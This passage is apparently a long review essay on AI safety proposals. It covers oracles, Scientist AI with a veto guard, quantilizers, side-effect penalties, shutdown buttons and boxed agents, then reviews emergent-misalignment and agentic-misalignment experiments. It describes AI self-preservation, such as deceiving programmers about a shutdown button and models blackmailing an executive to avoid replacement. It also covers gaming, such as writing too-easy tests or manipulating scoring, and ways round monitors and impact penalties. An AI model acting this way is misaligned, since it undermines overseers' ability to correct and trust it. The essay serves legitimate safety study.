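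In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a way round this, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Engineers who had an efficient approximation to AIXI could have it calculate a plan, then display it by a fixed procedure that has no utility function. People would question the program about the consequences, adjust it until the plan looked safe and then carry out the plan themselves. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's predictions combine a huge number of programs, and that its users would have no idea what those programs represent. AIXI can also only pursue goals defined over its own sensory input, so nobody knew how to ask it for a plan about the outside world.

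Whether Karnofsky's safeguard works depends on how much help people need to understand a plan. The wording of a fixed display isn't chosen for its effect on the reader, so the program can't use it to steer them. Such a display is enough to show a bus route, but it would leave Deep Blue's user with billions of chess positions. Ruling out any attention to the reader's reaction also rules out good explanations, as it does in Amodei's test for manipulation.

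Yudkowsky acknowledged that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right thing to build, but denied that it was the obvious choice or that it would make the institute's expertise irrelevant. Karnofsky had argued that practically all software works as a tool, but Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval.

### The oracle without goals

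At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt suggested discussing a simpler machine. It would translate a question from English into logic and probabilities, look up the relevant facts in a large database and return an answer. He thought Amodei found such a system plausible, while Yudkowsky believed that any system that understood English as well as people do would need so much additional reasoning that it would end up with goals.

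Yudkowsky estimated that an oracle without goals would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, who says in Open Philanthropy's transcript that he hadn't known Yudkowsky considered such a machine too hard to build, but not necessarily unsafe or incoherent. In Steinhardt's summary, Yudkowsky considered a system dangerous if it pursues goals both in its internal workings and in the world, and incoherent if it has goals only in its internal workings. Yudkowsky described a system with no goals in either place as "Safe but hard to make".

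Yudkowsky expected it to take so long because he thought people and AIs would build the first advanced AI together. He argued that an AI without goals would have no design goals, so it couldn't help design itself, and its programmers would have to understand all of its algorithms. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that programmers already used compilers and proof assistants, which have no goals but help people write software. Yudkowsky did not explain why better tools of this kind couldn't help much more.

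Large language models have since made his estimate look doubtful. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, and that developers usually add goals later by training it to follow instructions and win approval. So engineers built broadly knowledgeable predictors without first solving friendliness or understanding every algorithm inside them. Such a predictor is still far from the superhuman oracle Yudkowsky had in mind, and it can imitate people who have goals.

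The Google Maps AGI worried him more than the oracle did, because it already makes plans. He imagined users asking it for the code to run a protein facility that could cure malaria. The code it gives them also contains the beginnings of a small AI, labelled a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The AGI hasn't exactly hidden this component, but its explanation is hard to follow, so the users give up and run the code.

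Amodei expected them to catch the problem by asking for long-range predictions, since the future with the small AI would look very different from the future without it. Yudkowsky replied that someone might have stopped the program from looking more than a year ahead because they believed this made it safer. He also imagined an oracle that predicts that tiny machines will destroy the Earth whatever its users do, even if they switch it off. Amodei said they should switch it off anyway unless they had very high confidence in its honesty. He thought the dispute was mainly about transparency, and Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to make transparent.

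### Answers that change what they predict

A prediction can be accurate because people believed it. Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes a figure below 10 percent, customers leave their money in the bank and the real chance is 2 percent. If it publishes 10 percent or more, they rush to withdraw it and the real chance is 99 percent. The oracle would therefore be accurate whether it published 2 percent or 99 percent.

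Now suppose its makers reward it for accuracy, measured by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected error is 0.0196 if the oracle publishes 2 percent and 0.0099 if it publishes 99 percent. It scores better by causing the run on the bank, because collapse is more certain than survival. The oracle does this without lying and with no means of acting except its answers.

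In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. A random event determines whether anyone will read an answer. In, say, one case out of 100, a machine seals the answer and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. In the other 99 cases, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. If the bank has a 2 percent chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, answering 99 percent would give an expected error of about 0.96, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to start a run.

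This works only for questions that a machine can score without showing anyone the answer, and a question about the next decade takes a decade to score. The oracle also predicts only what will happen if nobody reads its answer. That is useful for warning engineers about a weak dam, because they want to know what will happen if they do nothing, but it doesn't tell them what will happen once the public hears the warning. The design removes the oracle's reason to influence its readers, but the oracle still has the goal of getting a high score, so a powerful enough one might have reason to interfere with the scoring machine.

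### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a predictor that has no such goal. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI, and he founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. In the 2025 paper, a world model generates theories about what caused the observations in its data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

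Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three ingredients of agency to escape human control: intelligence, the means to act, and goals. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no means of acting. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities and would have no preferences about what happens in the world. Given its data and initial assumptions, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. A real system would only approximate the correct probabilities, though the team expects the approximation to improve with more computing power.

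The system also considers many theories at once. Suppose a company wants to know whether a software update will cause a serious failure this month. The update may do what its author claims, contain an ordinary bug, or contain a hidden way in for attackers.

| Theory | Probability of theory | Chance of serious failure if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as described | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
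| Ordinary bug | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Hidden way in | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.44% |

A system that relied on the most likely theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. The average over all three theories is more than 14 times as high, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. Karnofsky's program makes a single prediction for each action and has no step that requires it to track the alternatives.

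The designers also want to prevent the system from adopting human motives from human writing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose converting most text into statements about who said what. If the data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records that a certain author wrote it, and separately estimates the probability that it is true. The system learns that people make threats, tell lies and try to stay alive, but it treats this as behaviour to explain, whereas a language model learns to imitate the text.

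Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers may not choose between versions based on their effects in the world, though they can record those effects as data for a later version. The paper calls this consequence-invariant training, and it removes the incentive that led the oracle to start a run on the bank.

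Self-fulfilling answers are still possible, and the designers have proposed two ways to handle them. In the 2025 proposal, the system predicts what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence on the world, much as the counterfactual oracle does. In the 2026 proposal, the system also predicts the effect of publishing each possible answer. In the bank example, it would find that 2 percent and 99 percent would each be accurate if published, and a separate program would choose between them using written rules. Somebody has to write a rule that prefers the outcome where the bank survives, so the design still needs some human values, but they stay outside the predictor, where people can check them.

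### How a veto works

Scientist AI could also supervise agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a control program blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In the simplest version, from 2025, the limit applies to the probability itself. If the company's limit is 1 percent, the control program blocks the update in the table.

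The 2026 version compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of harm when the system acts and *q* is the chance when it abstains, the excess risk is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

The system abstains if this number is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the company's chance of a serious failure this month is 0.1 percent without the update and 1.44 percent with it. The update multiplies the odds of failure by about 14.6, and the natural logarithm of that ratio gives an excess of 2.68. If the company allows the odds to rise by a factor of five at most, the threshold is 1.61 and the guard vetoes the update.

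Engineers then inspect the code. Their findings reduce the probability of a hidden way in to 0.01 percent and of an ordinary bug to 2 percent. The estimated chance of failure falls to 0.21 percent. The odds of failure are only about twice what they would be without the update, and the excess of 0.73 is below the threshold, so the guard lets the agent proceed. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent checks of this kind.

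The comparison with doing nothing matters most in an emergency. If attackers are already inside the system, the chance of serious harm might be 30 percent without a patch and 10 percent with it. A fixed limit of 1 percent would block the patch even though it lowers the risk, while the comparison would allow it. But the comparison can also be too strict, because it would block an action that raised a risk from one in a billion to one in ten million.

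Neither rule prevents small risks from adding up. If each of 200 actions carries an independent 0.5 percent chance of disaster, each passes a 1 percent limit, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. The guard therefore has to assess whole plans as well as single steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, it also needs to be at least as capable as the agent it supervises, or the agent may find a way round it. They planned to build a guard first by adapting an existing language model, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

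### Could training create hidden goals?

A system can develop goals that nobody rewarded it for having. The results in the 2026 paper are mathematical, and its main theorem addresses this worry. Bengio and colleagues treat training as a random process that could produce any of a vast number of predictors. They group the possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective and define *R* as the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. The theorem then says that

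probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is no more than one in a million, but the theorem provides no guarantee if training can multiply the fraction by a billion.

The authors expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. For example, to help an agent carry out a complicated attack, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly. If an attack needed 30 such mistakes, each with an independent chance of one half, the chance of all 30 occurring would be about one in a billion. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for steering the world.

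However, mistakes in a neural network are often not independent. A single fault, such as wrongly treating everything about power stations as harmless, could cause all 30 mistakes, and so could a hidden goal. The theorem allows for this, because such faults would increase *R* or *C*, but the authors argue that the two numbers are small without giving measurements from a trained system. They also list requirements for sorting text into claims and facts but don't provide a finished algorithm. The safety theorem doesn't address whether a system built this way would predict as well as an ordinary language model.

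The authors have a partial answer to Yudkowsky's demand for transparency. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that support an answer, and the predictor assigns each a probability. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion makes those probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. The authors concede that the network could still contain information that is never expressed in words. They argue that a hidden goal would then have to produce the kind of coordinated mistakes that the theorem treats as rare, so the case for safety again depends on *R* and *C*.

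The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data. If the data contains no sign of some hazard, even a perfect predictor will miss it, and the guard will let the action through. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes of this kind.

### Building agents on top

Tallinn's master program would also work with Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and feed the results back in. They note that someone could do this by accident or on purpose. The combined system would pursue whatever goal the user had typed, even though the predictor would never have goals of its own.

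The designers respond by putting the guard inside the loop, so that every action has to pass its veto before it is carried out. This improves on the arrangement Tallinn feared, in which nothing checked the oracle's advice before it took effect. It also makes the Scientist AI more useful than Karnofsky's tool, since people wouldn't have to approve each step of a long task themselves. But the guard is a separate piece of software, and an owner in a hurry can raise its threshold or remove it. The 2026 guarantee covers harmful goals that arise within the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around it.

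## Can an AI's aims be kept small enough to be safe?

Scientist AI can veto an agent's actions, but someone else sets the agent's goal. If that goal is small enough, the agent may do little damage even when Scientist AI fails to veto a harmful action. This is the idea behind task-directed AGI, also called a genie, which carries out orders that take only a bounded amount of effort.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, imagines ordering an AI to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI should do this and nothing more. It shouldn't paint everything else in case some of it turns out to be a car, or build self-replicating machines that keep going after the last car is painted. It also has to avoid poisonous paint and people standing in the way, and ask before it develops new technology. If someone presses an abort button, the AI and any machines it has built must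 stop.

The AI first has to understand which goal its users mean. In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot. Instead, it held the block far from the slot, where its cameras seemed to show the block inside. Yudkowsky suggests teaching the AI narrow concepts. An AI that has seen 20 burritos should make the 21st closely resemble them, so that nobody has to think of showing it a poisonous burrito as an example of what not to make.

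An AI may try far too hard even at a task that can be finished, such as making a pot of tea. Yudkowsky wants "mild optimization", where the AI does the job fairly well and then stops. The obvious design, a satisficer, accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. It could therefore build a second AI that maximises the score, since that plan would also pass the threshold and nothing in the satisficer's goal counts against it.

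Developers could instead try to limit the AI's abilities. Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains why this is difficult. A general intelligence doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers can't simply make it good at reasoning about one and bad at the other.

### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise form of mild optimization called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with an AI that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to avoiding a crash. A maximiser would choose the action with the highest expected profit. A quantilizer starts with the actions a human trader might take, weighted by how likely the trader is to take them. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the trader, and as *q* shrinks it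 behaves more like a maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the step that makes this safer. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person takes action *a*. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, so the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a* satisfies

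*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Now multiply both sides by the harm that each action does, which can't be negative, and add up the results over all actions:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from ordinary actions) / *q*.

This works without anyone having to describe the harm. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic. If *q* is 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000, which happens when every catastrophic action falls in the top 1 percent. If *q* is 0.000001, catastrophic actions could make up the whole top fraction, so the risk could be as high as 100 percent.

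But hard tasks need a small *q*, which weakens the guarantee. If ordinary actions accomplish a task with probability *s*, the quantilizer accomplishes it with probability at most *s*/*q*. So for an even chance of success, *q* can be at most 2*s*. The table shows the effect on the guarantee when one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic.

| How often ordinary actions succeed | Largest *q* for an even chance | Limit on the risk of catastrophe |
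|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000002 | None |

The guarantee is useful only when people succeed at a task far more often than they cause a disaster. A quantilizer could safely do what a good trader does on a good day, but it couldn't safely find a cure that no human team would find in a billion attempts. The limit on risk is a worst case, and the real risk may be much lower if the catastrophic actions don't score well. But if the score omits something important, some of the highest-scoring actions may well be catastrophic.

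The guarantee also weakens if the AI applies the rule separately to each step of a plan. With *q* at 0.1, the rule can make each step ten times as likely, so a six-step sequence can become a million times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but it requires a distribution of whole plans that people might follow.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is safe only if the heap is mostly good. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. One possible source is a learned model of a person, but a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty and leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from.

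Carey also shows that the bound on harm doesn't guarantee good results overall. Some ordinary actions may have large benefits that the AI's score leaves out, and a quantilizer may exclude those actions. If hidden benefits and hidden losses can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

He tested quantilizers on three computer games, training them on recordings of human play. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards. An AI trained to maximise this score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, with *q* at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. These results support using human behaviour as a restraint but give little evidence that quantilizing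 is better than imitating people.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an agent optimise less strongly will reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile, because the restriction affects harmless planning as much as harmful planning.

### Penalising side effects

A developer could instead let the AI try hard at its task but penalise it for changing anything else. Yudkowsky hopes that "big impact" will turn out to be a simpler concept than "bad impact". An AI that avoids all big impacts would also avoid the bad ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy relies on the same idea, since it leaves unchanged every attribute left out of the AI's objective.

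In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It compares the situations an AI can still bring about after acting with those it could have brought about otherwise, and penalises the AI for the ones it has lost. Suppose a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase. The robot can stand in nine places and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes 18 situations. The robot can reach all 18 while the vase is whole, but only half of them once it breaks the vase. If the measure ignores distance, the penalty for breaking it is 0.5 times a weight the designers choose. If a detour around the vase would lower the robot's reward by 0.2, the robot takes the detour when the weight is 1, but breaks the vase when the weight is 0.3, because the penalty is then only 0.15.

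Designers can use this penalty without telling the robot that vases are valuable. But the penalty depends on what they compare the result with, and comparing it with a world in which the AI did nothing leads to a failure called offsetting. In one of Krakovna's examples, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so a penalty for any difference from that world gives the robot a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Similarly, an AI that cured a patient could have a reason to make sure that the patient died anyway.

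One solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for one step from the current situation. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there counts as doing nothing, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

Relative reachability also doesn't penalise an AI for gaining a great deal of power, as long as it loses no options. Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed this with attainable utility preservation, which gives the AI a set of extra goals and penalises any change, up or down, in how well it could achieve them. Suppose its ability to achieve each of three extra goals is 10 if it does nothing. Cleaning the floor changes these figures to 10, 9 and 10, an average change of about 0.3. Taking over another computer changes them to 16, 14 and 15, an average change of 5. If the computer would raise the AI's reward for the task from 2 to 3, the penalty would outweigh the gain.

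The extra goals don't have to resemble human values. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the method with one randomly generated extra goal in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The AI completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is some evidence that an AI can detect large impacts without being given information about what people care about, at least in a simple world.

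The same year, Stuart Armstrong described a way for an AI to avoid the penalty. The AI builds a second machine that does whatever is useful for the task and also restrains the first AI, so that its ability to achieve the extra goals stays the same. The penalty remains small however powerful the second machine becomes, because it measures only the first AI's abilities. Designers could forbid the AI from building other machines, but they would have to define what counts as one. Yudkowsky lists further ways to keep measured impact low, including freezing everything within reach and altering people's brains so that they don't notice their cars are pink.

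### The shutdown button

A small goal doesn't make an AI willing to be shut down. As Yudkowsky points out in *Shutdown problem* (2016), even an AI whose only goal is to bring someone coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off before it delivers the coffee. An AI that lets people correct it or shut it down is called corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button.

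The goal is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. Unless the button is pressed, the agent should do its job, and any agents it builds should obey the button too. The natural design gives it one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another for when somebody does, which rewards shutting down. The difficulty is choosing the size of that reward.

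Suppose the job is worth 10 units of utility and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either action reduces the job's value by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Deceive the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
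|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets no reward for shutting down, it resists. With a reward of 20, it provokes the programmers into pressing the button, possibly by doing something harmful. In this example, it leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such limits exist whenever an agent can sacrifice some utility to make the press less or more likely. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, not from anything peculiar to shutdown.

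Setting the reward to 10, the amount the agent could get by continuing, makes it indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But the agent then also has no reason to maintain the button. If maintaining it reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, the agent does better by letting it break. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and Arbital's *Utility indifference* also describes the problem as open.

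They also rejected penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent that still benefits from misleading its programmers will search for a method that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted a machine that never runs the search.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) accepts the high reward and makes shutdown the AI's final goal. Shutdown is easier to define than most goals, and an AI that gains access to its own off-button will press it, so an escape from human control would end in shutdown. The danger, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an AI that can't yet reach the button may find that the quickest way to be shut down is to frighten people into doing it.

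The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences so that nobody has to choose the reward so carefully. He has proved that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control the shutdown button. One condition is that the agent can rank any two outcomes, and he suggests dropping it. His agent would prefer more success to less between two runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one.

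This lack of preference is different from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two holidays, adding a free lunch to one of them settles the choice. Thornley's agent would still have no preference after such a bonus, so it wouldn't give anything up to change the length of its run. In the example above, it compares the choices separately for each length. Deceiving the programmers leaves it with 9 instead of 10 if nobody presses the button, and gains it nothing if somebody does. It therefore doesn't interfere with the button, whether the reward for shutting down is 0, 10 or 20.

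In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in this way. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The reward for a run rose with the share of coins an agent collected out of those available in a run of that length, and it fell if the agent had often chosen that length before. The agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often and to collect nearly all the coins available in either. Agents trained in the usual way consistently chose whichever length offered more coins.

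The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce such preferences, but it shows this only in agents far too simple to deceive anyone. The design also works only if interfering with shutdown uses resources. If the agent could deceive its programmers without using any, it would have no reason to avoid doing so. And since it won't use resources to change when it shuts down, it won't use them to repair a broken shutdown button either, unless its programmers make repairs part of its task.

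### An AI with no use for the outside world

Time limits can also remove an agent's reasons to seek power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards. Each session is an episode, and the AI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI receives no reward for the remaining steps.

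The AI might persuade the operator to leave the room and build it an army, but by then it would have received all the reward it was working for, so power outside the room would be useless to it.

However, the AI learns how the world works from experience, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number is stored in a certain memory cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence as well as the correct one. The AI could then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell.

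Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour theories that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. They multiply each theory's initial probability by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs 20 extra cells starts out about a million times less likely. A theory that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one in which the outside world affects the current reward, because predicting with the second requires tracking outside events while the episode is running.

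They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onward, the AI always plans with a theory that gives it no reason to affect the outside world. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes but does so less often as the AI learns. These results make the design an exception to instrumental convergence, since the AI is generally intelligent but has no use for power beyond its room.

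The exception depends on strong assumptions. The room must let no information out while the door is closed, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. The true theory of the world must be among those the AI considers. This makes the algorithm impractical, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. The dangerous theories must also need more memory, which Cohen and colleagues support with evidence from game-playing programs but don't prove. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes pass before the AI becomes unambitious. For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that the AI would learn that an open door means no more reward before it knew enough to make elaborate plans.

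Even in the long run, the AI earns its reward by convincing the operator, and its answers may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this deception dangerous, because people can discover the fault and try again. That seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less so for the design of a new virus or power grid, where the first mistake could do serious harm. The AI has no reason to cause or prevent an accident outside the room.

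Engineers have applied a simpler version of the same idea to language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A model rewarded for passing its own tests can learn to write tests that are too easy. The researchers avoided this by rewarding each step according to whether an overseer approved of it, and giving the test-writing step no credit for later results. With this method, the model learns long-term strategies only as far as the overseer can recognise good ones.

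### Is a small task really simpler?

All these designs assume that a limited job is easier to specify safely than the whole of human values, but there is an argument for the opposite. "What this agent wants" may be a natural concept with a short mathematical definition that applies to any agent. A particular person's wants could be enormously complicated, but a machine with the right definition could work them out by studying the person. An order to do something "without undesirable side effects" looks short, but deciding which effects are undesirable depends on nearly everything people care about. For example, if an AI is ordered to make every car pink and does so, drivers may not notice an ambulance in time. Whether the delay counts as an undesirable side effect depends on how much people value a quick response.

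This is a good objection to a task AI that has to recognise every bad effect for itself, but a weaker one to an AI that avoids large changes and tells its users about those it expects. Turner's work with random goals suggests that some of this is possible without human values. The opposite approach, in which the machine discovers what people want, also needs more than a short definition. People may not have consistent wants. If the machine gets them wrong in situations that nobody has faced before, its makers can't check its answer the way they can check whether a car is pink.

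Another way to avoid judging side effects is to restrict what the AI thinks about, for example to a small cube of space in which it builds a machine. But an AI that ignores everything outside the cube would have no reason to limit the heat or poisonous waste leaving it. Supporters reply that the AI would at least not design this waste to escape notice, so people could put the cube somewhere remote and monitor what comes out.

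Christiano doubts that avoiding harm is any easier than predicting what people would say about harm. In comments on Arbital, he argues that an AI can't carry out instructions well unless it can predict its user, and that it could then predict the instructions too. If a genie works safely with a human giving the orders, he thinks it should also be safe when it predicts most of the orders and asks the human only occasionally, unless its predictions are badly wrong. In his view, predicting that people won't order their own deaths doesn't take a subtle understanding of human values, and he expects most mistakes to be regrettable but not catastrophic. A genie that needs a person for every medium-term decision would also be at a great disadvantage.

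Yudkowsky replies that even if an AI predicted a human's responses perfectly, a powerful search for plans could find one that the human would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He is more worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a person would give an important warning in one round of orders out of 100. Over 500 rounds, they would almost certainly give it at least once. But the most likely prediction for any single round is no warning, so an AI that always acted on the most likely prediction would never receive it. An AI that drew its predictions at random, with the right frequencies, would avoid this failure, but it would still miss a warning about something so new that nothing in its data suggested a person would object.

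## Have today's general-purpose models avoided harmful goals?

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that nobody had built. Companies have since trained general-purpose language models and deployed them as agents without first solving friendliness. The models' behaviour therefore tests the claim that developers can keep an AI from having non-trivially bad goals without giving it all of human values.

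### Acts, mistakes and goals

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the customer records. It may have mistaken them for a test copy, which clearer file labels would have prevented. It may have recognised the records and deleted them because that was the fastest way to make room, in which case a larger disk would have saved them. Or it may have been trying to destroy the records, in which case it would have deleted the backups too, however much space there was.

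The agent that hunts down the backups plainly has a harmful goal. The agent rushing to make room has a goal that sounds harmless, but it pursues that goal without regard for what it destroys, so it does more harm as it becomes more competent. Most of the evidence about today's models concerns this second kind of agent.

Someone who sees only the deletion can't tell the three cases apart. The problem is easier with a dog, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, because we can safely assume the dog wants food and then infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. Nobody knows which drives a language model has, if it has any, so an observer has to infer both its goals and its beliefs from the same behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four possible causes of the same suspicious output. The model may be following an ambiguous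 instruction, playing a role, applying a habit from training such as "finish the task", or pursuing a real internal goal. Experimenters have to vary the circumstances to find out which it is, and many of the best-known experiments varied them too little.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. In about 20 percent of its answers, it recommended something dangerous, said that AIs should rule over people, or was hostile in some other way. The original GPT-4o never did this. When the users in the training data instead asked for the same flawed code for a class on computer security, the hostile answers disappeared.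 Because the code was the same in both cases, the cause was apparently what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Researchers have since produced the effect by training models from several developers on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). But the effect is less consistent than the first result suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the rate in the original study was only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance, which suggests that the eight questions were unusually likely to elicit it. Its own tests compared models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed one sentence with "end the friendship" after the secure training, and with a plan to confront the person with a gun after the insecure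 training. Seven other models, with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, did not show the effect. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on insecure code produces the effect only in the versions built for programming.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are graded. Researchers usually have another language model grade them, and when Gupta and colleagues regraded one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88 percent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.52 percent after training on toilet humour. These figures can't be subtracted from Betley's 6 percent, because the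 models and judges were different, but they show that some of the damage may come from any unusual training.

It's also doubtful that the altered models have a goal. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, cheating and other narrow material, and found that they contradict themselves when asked the same question again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two models that misbehave equally often can do so in entirely different ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would bring out bad answers from how the model processed those questions before the narrow training. These findings look more like signs of a disturbed character than of a plan, since a model that says it wants to rule people in one answer but not in the next would be bad at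 seizing power.

The experiment still counts against an optimistic reading of the first claim. The training data contained nothing about ruling people, and its makers could not have found the change by checking the model's code.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, placed 16 unaltered models from several developers in the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the agent has the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. The blackmail almost disappeared when the agent faced neither a replacement nor a conflict over its goal.

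The researchers had left the agent few other ways to keep its job and had put the compromising emails where it was bound to find them. A model trained on many thrillers may just continue the story. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If it had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have used blackmail more often in the runs it described as tests.

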